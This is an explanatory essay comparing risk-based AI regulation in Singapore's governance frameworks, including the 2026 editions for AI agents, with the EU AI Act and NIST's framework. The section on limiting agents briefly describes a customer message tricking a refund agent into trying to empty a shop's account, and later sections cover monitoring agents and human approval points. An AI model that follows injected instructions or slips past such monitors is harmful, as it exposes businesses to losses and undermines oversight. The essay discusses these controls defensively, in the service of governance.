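# Risk-based regulation of AI in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

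## What it means to regulate AI as a risk

Risk regulation is law and official guidance that aims to measure and reduce possible harms across a society, mostly before they happen, while accepting some risk in return for a technology's benefits. Governments have long used it for food additives, medicines, chemicals and banks, and in recent years they have applied it to artificial intelligence. In *The Developing Law of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2023) observed that regulators in different parts of the world were arriving at much the same rules. Developers are expected to look after their data sets, carry out an impact assessment, reduce the harms they find and, in Kaminski's words, "maybe disclose some things to someone". An impact assessment is a documented process of identifying, judging and usually reducing the harms a system may cause.

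Kaminski worked from three texts. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, released at Davos in January 2019 with a second edition a year later, offers guidance to companies. The EU AI Act, a draft when Kaminski wrote and law since 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets binding requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished in January 2023, helps organisations map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. The Singapore and NIST frameworks are soft law, meaning official guidance that nobody is legally required to follow.

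Three texts are a thin basis for a claim about regulators in general, and none was legally binding in early 2023. *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a longer article by Kaminski from the same year, makes a similar comparison of five texts: the draft AI Act, the NIST framework, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and two American bills. Kaminski chose them for their likely influence and their variety, so they are not a random sample. Their variety still counts in favour of the thesis, because texts chosen partly for their differences turned out to share a central tool.

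### Bans, liability and risk regulation

Risk regulation allows a use and tries to make it less harmful beforehand, whereas a ban prohibits the use and liability makes whoever is responsible pay after somebody is hurt. A ban would keep self-driving cars off the road, and liability would let the family of a dead pedestrian sue the manufacturer. Risk regulation would have the manufacturer test the brakes, work out how often they fail and fix what it can before the car carries anybody. Some people will still die, which the regulator accepts because human drivers kill people too, more than 38,000 a year by the figure Kaminski cites.

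The word "risk" already implies much of what it means to regulate AI as a risk. Unlike dangers, which people avoid, risks are things people take, usually because they want something in return. Risks also lie in the future and concern populations more than individuals. They lend themselves to calculation, and the formal definition of a risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. A risk regulator looks at the rate of injuries across a population, whereas a court would look at one person's injury.

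The boundaries between risk regulation, liability and bans are not clear. A company that expects lawsuits takes more care, so liability reduces risk as well as compensating for harm, and some scholars count it as risk regulation for that reason. Kaminski sometimes contrasts bans with risk regulation and sometimes lists them among its tools, and the EU AI Act contains both bans and risk management. The two usages are consistent if risk regulation is a starting point from which the regulator expects most uses of AI to go ahead and bans only the few whose risk looks too high to accept.

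### Three groups of tools

Kaminski sorts the tools of risk regulation into precaution, assessment and mitigation, and measures after release. These groups overlap, and food and chemicals law has examples of each.

Precautionary tools keep a technology out of general use until somebody has shown it to be safe enough. They include bans, licences and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision without fear of enforcement. The classic example is the Delaney Clause, which the US Congress added to federal food law in 1958. It banned any food additive that research showed might cause cancer, however small the dose.

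Assessment and mitigation requires the developer, or less often the user, to identify what could go wrong and reduce the risk. The law permits some risk to remain. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, sets tolerance levels for hormones in beef. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows how far American thinking had moved since Delaney. The original act required the Environmental Protection Agency to make a case that a new chemical posed an "unreasonable" risk before it could demand tests, and deciding what was unreasonable meant weighing the danger against the benefit.

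Risk regulation after a product's release includes monitoring, licences that a regulator can withdraw, fail-safe modes and recalls, such as when a company pulls contaminated food from the shops.

AI rules rely mostly on assessing and mitigating risk. Kaminski calls this approach risk regulation "lite", because companies do much of the assessment themselves and most other tools of risk regulation go unused. Of the texts she compared, the EU AI Act uses the widest mix of tools, including bans on some systems and monitoring of others after release.

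### Four models and their descendants

Risk regulation developed separately in several fields. Kaminski distinguishes four models that the drafters of AI rules have borrowed from, often without saying which.

American agencies developed the most mathematical model of risk regulation between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be, put a figure on it, and compare that figure with the cost of prevention. Harms that nobody can measure are hard to regulate under this model. Many American policymakers mean only this model when they talk about risk regulation.

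Another American law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), relies on public disclosure. Before a project starts, those responsible for it must publish an environmental impact statement that sets out the likely damage, so that the public can debate it. NEPA does not limit the damage, so an agency that has honestly described a bad project may still go ahead with it. Critics regard this as the law's great weakness.

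The British model began with the Hampton Report of 2005, a review of how the country's regulators inspected businesses. Philip Hampton wanted them to concentrate on the greatest risks. Under this approach, a regulator starts from risks rather than rules. It decides how much risk to tolerate, scores each firm or activity by its likely harm (for example, high, medium or low) and assigns inspectors accordingly. Financial and environmental regulators in other countries adopted the method.

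In enterprise risk management, a company identifies the risks it faces, reduces them, checks the results and repeats the process, largely to protect itself from lawsuits, fines and lost business. Government can stay out of it, or encourage it by publishing good practice or promising more lenient treatment to firms that follow it. The process depends heavily on office culture, because it fails if engineers are afraid to tell a manager that a design is dangerous.

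Singapore's framework and NIST's both grew out of enterprise risk management. A company following the Singapore guidance can handle AI risks within its existing risk management structure. NIST built its AI framework on its earlier one for cybersecurity, which came out of the same corporate tradition. Kaminski traces the EU AI Act both to the British model, because the Act has tiers of risk, and to European product safety law.

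The Act seems to draw less on British risk-based regulation than on product safety law. Hampton wanted to ration inspectors' time, whereas the Act's tiers determine which rules apply to a system. More of the Act's machinery comes from the law on products such as lifts, including the check before sale, the reliance on technical standards and the use of private inspection bodies. None of the three instruments is based mainly on NEPA or the American cost-benefit model.

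### One name, several kinds of impact assessment

These differences in origin cause the most confusion over the impact assessment. Kaminski found this tool under five names in the five texts her longer article examines. The EU AI Act calls it a "conformity assessment", the GDPR calls it a "data protection impact assessment", and NIST's framework describes it as the functions of mapping, measuring and managing. Each involves looking for risks, reducing them and keeping a record, but the record's purpose and readers differ considerably.

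In the NEPA tradition, an impact assessment is a public document, written once before a project begins, that citizens can read and dispute. A Washington State bill, which had not been enacted when Kaminski wrote, came closest to this for AI. It would have required a state agency that wanted an automated decision system to publish a draft report for public comment and then get approval from the state's chief information officer.

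In the EU tradition, a company assesses its own system against the legal requirements instead of getting a licence from a regulator. For some products, it pays an outside body to do the assessment. It keeps the evidence in case a regulator asks for it. In enterprise risk management, by contrast, a firm carries out assessments continually as part of its own work and need not show them to anyone outside.

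It is difficult for an assessment to be candid, open to the public and frequently repeated all at once. Defenders of the corporate model argue that people will write down less if they expect the public or a competitor to read their assessment. Public consultation is slow and expensive, so nobody can repeat it every time a system changes. A private process, even a candid one, gives the people affected nothing to object to. When campaigners ask for impact assessments and lawmakers agree, the two sides may therefore mean different things by the term. Kaminski attributes many of the recurring disputes over AI rules to critics wanting something like NEPA and getting enterprise risk management instead. The two approaches can be combined, as in the EU AI Act, which joins its check before release to a risk management process that runs for the whole life of the system.

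### The case for acting in advance

Courts can already compensate people injured by a product, so a regulator who wants to step in earlier has to explain why lawsuits are not enough. The reason is that lawsuits do several things badly.

Many AI harms affect large numbers of people who do not know about them. Kaminski describes a 2019 *Science* study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that large American health systems and insurers used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of inequities in health care. The algorithm therefore rated Black patients as healthier than they were, which cut the number it identified for extra care by more than half.

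A patient who missed out would probably not have found out why. Even one who did would have faced the expense of suing a large organisation over a single place in a programme, and each affected patient had good reason to wait for someone else to sue first. Scholars compare this with pollution because in both cases the company does not bear the harm it causes, so it has little incentive to prevent it. A regulator that requires the developer to test the system before release addresses the risk to all the patients at once.

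Causes are hard to prove, and worse, the legal process can settle on the wrong one. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, the first documented case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Investigators found that the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a video at the time, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

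The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes to prevent future ones, found problems beyond the driver's conduct. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one without shortening the shifts. It had also overridden Volvo's automatic braking, which in Volvo's tests would have avoided the crash seventeen times out of twenty. Uber's software never identified Herzberg as a person, and it alerted Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact. Charging the driver with a crime does not fix these problems in Uber's other cars.

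Tempe was also a relatively easy case because there was a video, a federal inquiry and only one company in charge. Someone who suspects that a scoring system has treated them unfairly may have to deal with software that even its programmers cannot fully explain, trade secrecy claims, several firms that each built a part, and the cost of an expert witness.

Regulation can also address harm that has not happened yet. A person whose data a company has handled carelessly may suffer identity theft five years later, or never. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a mere risk of future harm does not entitle a person to sue for damages in federal court. A regulator can act without an injured plaintiff, and can influence the design of a system while the developer can still change it. A legislature or agency can also settle society-wide questions, such as how much efficiency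 to give up for fairness, that a judge hearing a dispute between two parties is badly placed to decide.

People who argue for regulating early, Kaminski among them, concede that foresight is the argument's weak point. It is easy to predict that software will fail and that people who supervise machines will get bored, but much harder to predict how a given system will fail, and officials usually know less about the system than the company does. This seems more a reason to keep monitoring systems after release, with liability as a backstop, than a reason to delay regulation. The argument supports licences and bans as much as self-assessment by the developer, so choosing the lighter tool needs a separate defence. The argument is also strongest for harms that can be counted, which often excludes injuries to dignity or privacy.

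### Why regulators start with data

The first item on the shared list of duties is the data set. A system trained on poor data reproduces the faults in that data. Kaminski illustrates this with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face in a photograph male or female. The study did not test whether the programs could identify whose face it was, so it was not a study of facial recognition, although Kaminski and many others describe it as one.

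They began with two existing collections of photographs that researchers used to measure face software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, and darker-skinned women only 4.4% and 7.4%. A program could mislabel every darker-skinned woman in the first collection and still get more than 95% of the people in it right. So Buolamwini and Gebru put together a collection of their own, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled the grade of each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point medical classification of skin types, and the researchers counted the three lighter grades as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They ran the programs in April and May 2017, with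 these error rates:

| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that quoted only the "everyone" column could have called its product about 90% accurate and ready for the market, but IBM's program misclassified one in three darker-skinned women. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were sharp and consistent. They found much the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

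The study is weaker evidence about causes. None of the companies had disclosed their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru measured the skew in public test collections and could only infer a similar skew in the training data. They also warned that dark skin might not be the whole explanation, since it might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested the effect of hair because most of the misclassified dark-skinned women wore it short. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites an analysis in which skin type had minimal effect, and treats the source of the gap as still unknown. A regulator can require companies to report error rates by group without knowing the cause, and the reports would still expose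 the gap. Requiring more dark-skinned faces in the training data might not address the real cause.

The numbers in the table are now out of date. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group, so publicity seems to explain much of the improvement at the three named companies.

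Amazon later improved its program. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's programs were much more accurate on darker-skinned women than the programs of 2017 had been. The researchers also trained their own classifier from openly available components, and it showed about the same gap as the old commercial products. This suggests that the companies had fixed their own products, and that the problem could recur in any system built without the same attention.

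The gaps have persisted in related tasks. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) found that software for locating faces in pictures did slightly worse on darker skin, with an error measure of 9.7% against 8.5% for lighter skin. NIST, the agency behind the AI Risk Management Framework, is the main tester of face recognition software. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), its 2019 evaluation found false positive rates that differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. NIST still runs such tests. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups remained in the latest results for one-to-one matching, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person.

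## Singapore's voluntary framework and its 2026 edition for AI agents

Singapore wrote its framework for companies to apply to themselves. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator, published the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, in 2020. Singapore's data protection law gives the commission's role to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), so both names refer to the same body. The newest edition is published under the IMDA name.

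The guidance is for companies in any sector that deploy AI on a large scale. It is not meant for a firm whose office software gained an AI feature in an update. It does not cover legal liability, intellectual property, the effects of AI on jobs and competition, or catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack on a company that depends heavily on AI. Companies may choose which parts to adopt.

### Two principles and four areas of guidance

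The framework starts from two principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric", meaning that people's well-being and safety come first in design and use. PDPC concedes that no company can meet the first principle perfectly, and asks each to get as close as it can. Because the principles are broad, most of the text turns them into working practices in four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with customers and other stakeholders.

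Internal governance means giving particular people responsibility for each stage of an AI project, training them, and making sure that senior managers hear about problems. The framework gives the example of Mastercard, which scores every proposed AI project for risk, using factors such as the sources of the data and the effect on individuals. High-risk projects go to a council that includes the company's chief data, privacy and information security officers, while low-risk projects go to development without review. This saves the council time, but it makes senior review depend on the initial score.

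### The risk impact assessment

Singapore's version of the impact assessment is in paragraph 3.13. A company first sets out its commercial objectives, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs them against the risks of using AI. It identifies the risks, reduces them, prepares a response plan in case mitigation fails, and then repeats these steps. It documents the process in a "risk impact assessment", which it reviews periodically.

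The framework advises a company to ask which people are most vulnerable to the system, how it affects them and how to get feedback from them. If managers choose a deployment that conflicts with the company's own values, they should do so consciously and write down their reasons. The framework comes closest to precaution when it advises a company to consider doing without AI if using it ethically would cost more than the expected benefit.

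According to PDPC, the document helps a company to use its AI with confidence and to answer challenges from individuals, other businesses and regulators. The assessment follows the tradition of enterprise risk management, so a person who wants to challenge a decision has no right to read the document and may not know that it exists. The company also weighs risks by its own corporate values. PDPC says only that these values could reflect the norms of the surrounding society.

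### Five data practices

The advice on data is more concrete and addresses the problem that Buolamwini and Gebru found in collections of photographs. PDPC recommends five practices.

A company should first know the lineage of its data, meaning where they came from, who collected them and what has happened to them since. Backward lineage traces data from their final use to their source, forward lineage traces them from source to use, and end-to-end lineage does both. Engineers who notice a strange decision can use this record to look for the faulty source. If data bought from another firm mix several sources that nobody can separate any longer, the company should assess the risk of using them.

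The framework lists eight aspects of data quality. The company asks whether the values are accurate, whether any are missing, whether the source is credible, how recent the data are and whether they suit the purpose. It also asks whether joining datasets has damaged the data, whether a machine can read them easily, and whether people have filtered, labelled or edited them.

Data can be biased in two common ways. Selection bias occurs when the data do not represent the conditions in which the model will work. PDPC gives the example of training face recognition only on Asian faces when the population includes other people. Another example is a count of vehicles in the business district on a weekday, which would include too few bicycles to represent transport across Singapore. Measurement bias occurs when the collecting device skews the data in one direction, as a camera with the wrong filter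 setting does. To reduce bias, a company can draw on a variety of reliable sources and keep the data as complete as possible. It should be cautious about deleting attributes, because a firm that removes sex and race from its records at the start can no longer check whether its results differ by either.

The fourth practice is to use different data for training, testing and validation. A model can do very well on examples it has already seen, so its score on the training data is weak evidence of how it will treat new cases. In PDPC's scheme, the test data measure the model's accuracy and the validation data provide a final check. (Machine learning textbooks usually use the two names the other way round.) The company can also test the model on different demographic groups to see whether it systematically disadvantages any of them. If the company can't split the data, because it has too few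 examples or starts from a model that someone else has trained, it should keep the risk of bias in mind and find other safeguards.

Finally, the company should review its datasets periodically and update them where necessary, including with data from the system's actual use. Using that data can create what the framework calls reinforcement bias. For example, a lender that retrains its model on the loans the model approved doesn't learn whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the new model may repeat and reinforce earlier mistakes.

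The test on demographic groups is the most valuable practice here, since Buolamwini and Gebru used such a test to expose the failures of IBM's program. But the framework recommends it only "where applicable" and sets no limit on how much results may differ between groups before a product is released. A company could follow all five practices, find a gap like IBM's, take some steps to reduce it and still sell the product.

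The advice on models is even less strict. Explaining, repeating and auditing every algorithm would cost too much, so PDPC suggests that companies focus on the features that affect people most. Explanations don't have to be technical. For example, telling rejected borrowers that they would have been approved with 15% less average debt may be more useful to them than describing the model. If nobody can explain a model, the company can at least check that it produces the same result for the same case, and that the result doesn't change when only a person's race or gender does.

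### How much a human should be involved

The best-known part of the framework helps a company decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. PDPC distinguishes three levels:

- With a human in the loop, the system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor may use AI to suggest diagnoses, but the doctor makes the final one.
- With a human over the loop, the system runs while a person monitors it and can take control or adjust it. The framework compares this to a driver who changes a satellite navigation route because of traffic.
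- With a human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody can override it. Examples include product recommendations in an online shop.

To choose between them, the company places its system on a two-by-two matrix, based on the probability and severity of harm to the individual or organisation a decision concerns. In the general version, PDPC does not assign a level of human involvement to each cell, so the company still has to choose one. It also considers other factors, such as whether the harm is physical, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a person could realistically take part in the decision. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises more firmly that a person should be able to take control, or at least shut the system down safely.

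The framework works through one case in full, in which an online shop wants to recommend food to customers automatically, based on what they have browsed and bought. PDPC suggests that the harm could be a recommendation that does not meet the customer's perceived needs. The severity is low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability may be high or low, depending on how good the software is. The shop therefore keeps humans out of the loop, with regular reviews in case the risks or society's values change. Probability did not affect this result because the shop had already classed the consequences of a mistake as minor.

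That classification depends on how the shop defines harm. If harm means recommending a product with nuts to someone whose purchases suggest a nut allergy, the same software moves into a high-severity cell, because a mistake could be fatal even though the customer still decides whether to buy. The shop could also count the effect of steering people with diabetes towards sweets week after week. Each recommendation does little damage, but the total may be considerable. The framework acknowledges that some risks appear only at the level of a group, and gives the example of a popular share-tipping algorithm that makes a whole market more volatile. However, the matrix scores the harm that a decision does to the person it concerns, so it is likely to rate a small harm to each of many people as low.

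The framework's real-world example is Grab, a Singaporean company that offers rides, food delivery and payments. Grab's software matches passengers with drivers, considering which trips drivers prefer and where they like to start and end the day. It makes more than 5,000 matches a minute. Grab concluded that people could not review so many decisions in the time available, and that a poor match would usually do little or no harm to life. It therefore left humans out of the loop but continued to review the model's performance.

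Harm to life is a narrow test for a system that also distributes work. A driver who keeps getting short trips with distant pickups loses income, and if the software did this to drivers in one district or age group, the loss could be serious without endangering anyone. A broader definition of harm might have led Grab to put a person over the loop, who would watch how earnings vary between groups of drivers and could change the settings. It would not have put a human in the loop, because if each trip took ten seconds to review, Grab would need more than 800 reviewers working at every moment.

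So the company's definition of harm decides the result in the shop's case but matters less in Grab's, where the volume of decisions rules out the strictest option anyway. It makes sense to leave the definition to companies because, as PDPC points out, a hospital worried about wrong diagnoses and a clothes shop worried about wrong recommendations cannot use the same one. Answering the risk impact assessment's questions about vulnerable people should also lead an honest company to a broader definition. But no outsider has the power to object if a company chooses a narrow one.

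### What a company gains in law by adopting it

The framework is not legally binding, as Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) confirms. Under paragraph 2.12, adopting the framework helps a company demonstrate that it had accountable practices in managing and protecting data, for example under Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, but does not excuse it from any existing law or regulation.

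This is much less than a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they follow certain steps, because PDPC offers no immunity, reduced penalty or presumption of compliance. The help also concerns data practices, which are only one part of what can go wrong with an AI system. If a customer accused a company of unfair treatment, the company could use its records to show that it had been careful, but they would hurt its case if they showed that managers knew about a bias and released the system anyway. PDPC also warns companies that following the framework does not mean they comply with other rules that may apply in finance, health care and law.

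### From generative AI to agents

Singapore has kept the 2020 edition and added to it as the technology changed. In May 2024 it published a framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. This framework covers nine areas, including incident reporting, independent testing and ways to show that content came from AI. It addresses both the developers of models and the companies that use them.

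Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework's edition for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as systems that plan and act over several steps to reach a goal a user has set. An agent might search the web, change a customer database or make a payment. Its errors can therefore do more than mislead a reader, as a chatbot's do. If an agent invents a stock figure, for example, other agents further down the supply chain may order too much.

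The 2026 edition is also voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Its four dimensions are assessing and limiting risks at the start, making humans meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling people to use agents responsibly.

The assessment still combines probability and severity, which the new edition calls likelihood and impact. IMDA now lists what raises each of them, with examples:

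| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| External systems | Uses internal tools | Uses outside services or the open web |
| Scope of action | Can read a database | Can change it |
| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the company |
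| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced policy on sharing data |

Autonomy and complexity affect how likely a mistake is, and access to external systems affects both likelihood and impact. The other factors affect the impact.

The list partly solves the problem with the 2020 matrix. An engineer or auditor can check whether an agent can write to a database, while people may disagree about whether a mistaken recommendation counts as harm. A company that wanted to class a risky agent as safe would have to misdescribe the system. The company still has to judge how much error is tolerable. After taking precautions, it also decides whether it can accept the remaining risk, called residual risk, on which IMDA sets no limit.

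### Limiting what an agent can do

IMDA recommends that companies make an agent safer by restricting both the tools and data it can use (its "action-space") and its freedom to decide how to proceed (its autonomy).

Under the framework, a company should give an agent only the tools and data its task requires. A coding assistant that already has the current software documentation may not need to search the web. An agent that only has to look up information should not have permission to change sensitive records. For risky work such as running code, the company can confine the agent to a closed environment with little access to networks or data. The company should also be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

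An agent's autonomy depends partly on its instructions. An agent that has to follow a written procedure makes fewer choices than one told to use its own judgement, so its behaviour is easier to predict.

Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so the company can trace who is responsible for its actions. As a rule, a user should not be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. IMDA admits that current identity systems handle these requirements poorly. They are usually designed for one person with fixed permissions, while an agent may work for several people with different permissions or create other agents to help it.

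A shop could combine these limits on an agent that handles refunds. The agent would need to read orders and issue refunds, but not to see other customers' records or browse the web. The shop could give it a written procedure and a maximum amount, and record every refund under the agent's own identity. If a customer's message tricked the agent into trying to empty the shop's account, the maximum would limit the loss. Limits on access have this advantage over instructions, which a clever message may persuade the agent to ignore.

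### Where humans should approve an agent's actions

In place of the three levels of 2020, the agent framework describes four. A person may approve every step, approve significant steps while working alongside the agent, approve only critical steps, or merely observe and perhaps audit the results afterwards. IMDA recommends that companies mark the points at which an agent has to stop and ask. It suggests four kinds:

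- high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive data, making a final decision in health care or law, or doing something that might create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making a payment or sending a message
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything else the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain price

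If companies took the second item literally, agents that send email or make payments would constantly ask for permission. IMDA recognises that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, much as Grab's staff could not review every trip. After approving many harmless requests, people may also stop reading them because of alert fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, especially if it has worked well before.

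IMDA recommends keeping each approval request short and clear, training reviewers to recognise common failures, and auditing whether their reviews work. Sometimes a reviewer should be able to edit the agent's plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Companies should also add automatic monitoring that raises an alert if, for instance, an agent tries to open a system it has no permission to use. A serious alert can halt the agent until a person has investigated. The monitor may itself be an AI agent, which deals with the volume. But two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistakes, so the company still needs some simpler checks.

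Before release, companies should test whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools in the right order and handles errors. They should run the tests many times, because an agent may behave differently on each run. They should also test agents both individually and in groups. They should then release agents gradually, perhaps starting with experienced users or less important systems.

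Responsibility extends to suppliers and users. A company that buys an agent should settle in the contract who is responsible for security and performance, and should reduce the agent's role if the supplier's product lacks adequate controls. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees need training, partly so that they keep their skills. If agents take over the simple tasks that teach junior staff their trade, the company may later have nobody competent to supervise the agents.

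### The May 2026 update

IMDA revised the agent framework after four months. Version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published on 20 May and amended on 5 June, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It now includes controls and logging among an agent's core components, alongside its model, memory and tools. It adds factors to the risk assessment, including the complexity of the whole system and the use of other companies' products. It also adds advice on managing changes, because a small change in a complex system can have large effects.

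The most useful addition concerns automation bias. The framework now recommends that companies monitor how often human reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. A company can then see from its logs if a reviewer approves every request within two seconds, and is therefore probably not reading them. The earlier version recommended audits of human oversight, and these two measures give auditors data to use.

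The update also has case studies from organisations such as the bank OCBC, Tencent, Google and Workday, and one from IMDA on applying the guidance to the agent software OpenClaw. These help to show that companies can follow the advice, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents harm, since organisations that volunteer a case study are likely to be among the more careful and to choose a project that went well. The older evidence of adoption has the same problem. CUJO AI's *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), a press release reposted by one of the adopters, counted fifteen global companies that had adopted the original framework. That is a small number, and adoption could mean anything from a new review board to a few practices the company already had.

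### AI Verify and the assurance pilot

Singapore has also tried to give companies a way to back up their claims with tests. In May 2022, IMDA and PDPC launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit built around eleven principles, including fairness, robustness and explainability. A company runs technical tests on its own model, answers questions about its procedures and receives a report that it can show to customers. In 2023, Singapore made the software open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it. AI Verify has no pass mark, and its reports do not certify that a system is safe or free of bias.

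The first toolkit suited models that classify things or predict numbers better than it suited chatbots. In 2025, the foundation and IMDA ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Neither the 2020 risk impact assessment nor a self-run AI Verify test requires outside testers. Because participation was voluntary, the pilot could show how outside testing might work, but not how a typical company's system would perform. IMDA is also preparing guidelines for testing AI agents, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026).

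### The Monetary Authority's guidelines for finance

Banks and insurers face firmer expectations. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after a consultation from November 2025 to January 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reported that institutions may introduce them in two phases. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and the parts on controls over the life of a system and on the institution's capabilities apply from 7 October 2028.

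Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Institutions should oversee AI risks with clear lines of accountability, manage them throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from other companies, and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk. The board and senior management are responsible for oversight, which includes setting the institution's appetite for risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution also remains accountable for AI that a supplier develops or operates for it. The 2020 framework was less strict, suggesting that a company might ask its supplier for help explaining how a product works.

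The content is similar to the Model Framework's, but the regulator's position is different. MAS guidelines are not law, and breaking them is not an offence, but MAS supervises the institutions they cover and can take poor compliance into account when it judges how risky an institution is. A bank that defined harm as narrowly as the online food shop did might have to defend the definition to MAS. Each institution still uses its own judgement about how to meet the guidelines, given how it uses AI. Tan reported that MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

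### Why Singapore has no general AI law

Singapore officially presents its voluntary approach as a balanced one. In the 2020 press release, it argued that the approach could encourage innovation, protect consumers and serve as a common global reference point. The explanation had changed little by 2026, when Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) described a "practical and balanced approach" that sets guardrails and leaves space for innovation. Singapore has no AI law, but companies must still follow existing data protection and industry-specific laws.

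Speed of revision is a better reason to prefer guidance than balance, since a law can also be balanced. IMDA calls the agent framework a living document and revised it within four months. Few legislatures could amend a statute that quickly, and a law on agents drafted in 2020 would probably have described the wrong technology. Voluntary guidance may also attract more candid case studies, because a company can describe its difficulties to IMDA without admitting to a breach of the framework.

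Because the framework is voluntary, it reaches only the companies that choose to follow it, and those are probably the ones that needed it least. A legislature could try to combine wide reach with flexibility by fixing a few duties in law and leaving the technical detail to guidance that officials can update. Singapore has moved in that direction only in finance, which already had a supervisor.

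## How the EU AI Act sorts AI by risk

The EU AI Act sets most risk levels in law, whereas Singapore's framework leaves each company to judge how risky its AI is. To find out which of the Act's rules apply, a company checks a set of lists for its system and seldom has to estimate the probability or severity of harm. Most duties fall on the provider, the company or person that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work.

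The lists exist in three versions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, passed a much longer version in 2024. They amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| | April 2021 draft | 2024 Act | After the 2026 amendments |
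|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Four | Eight | Also sexual deepfakes without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk products | Safety components, and products that are themselves AI, if the product needs an outside check | The same | Narrower definition of a safety component; machinery mostly under its own law |
| High-risk uses | Everything on the Annex III list | The list, minus systems exempt under Article 6(3) | The same, with less to register for an exempt system |
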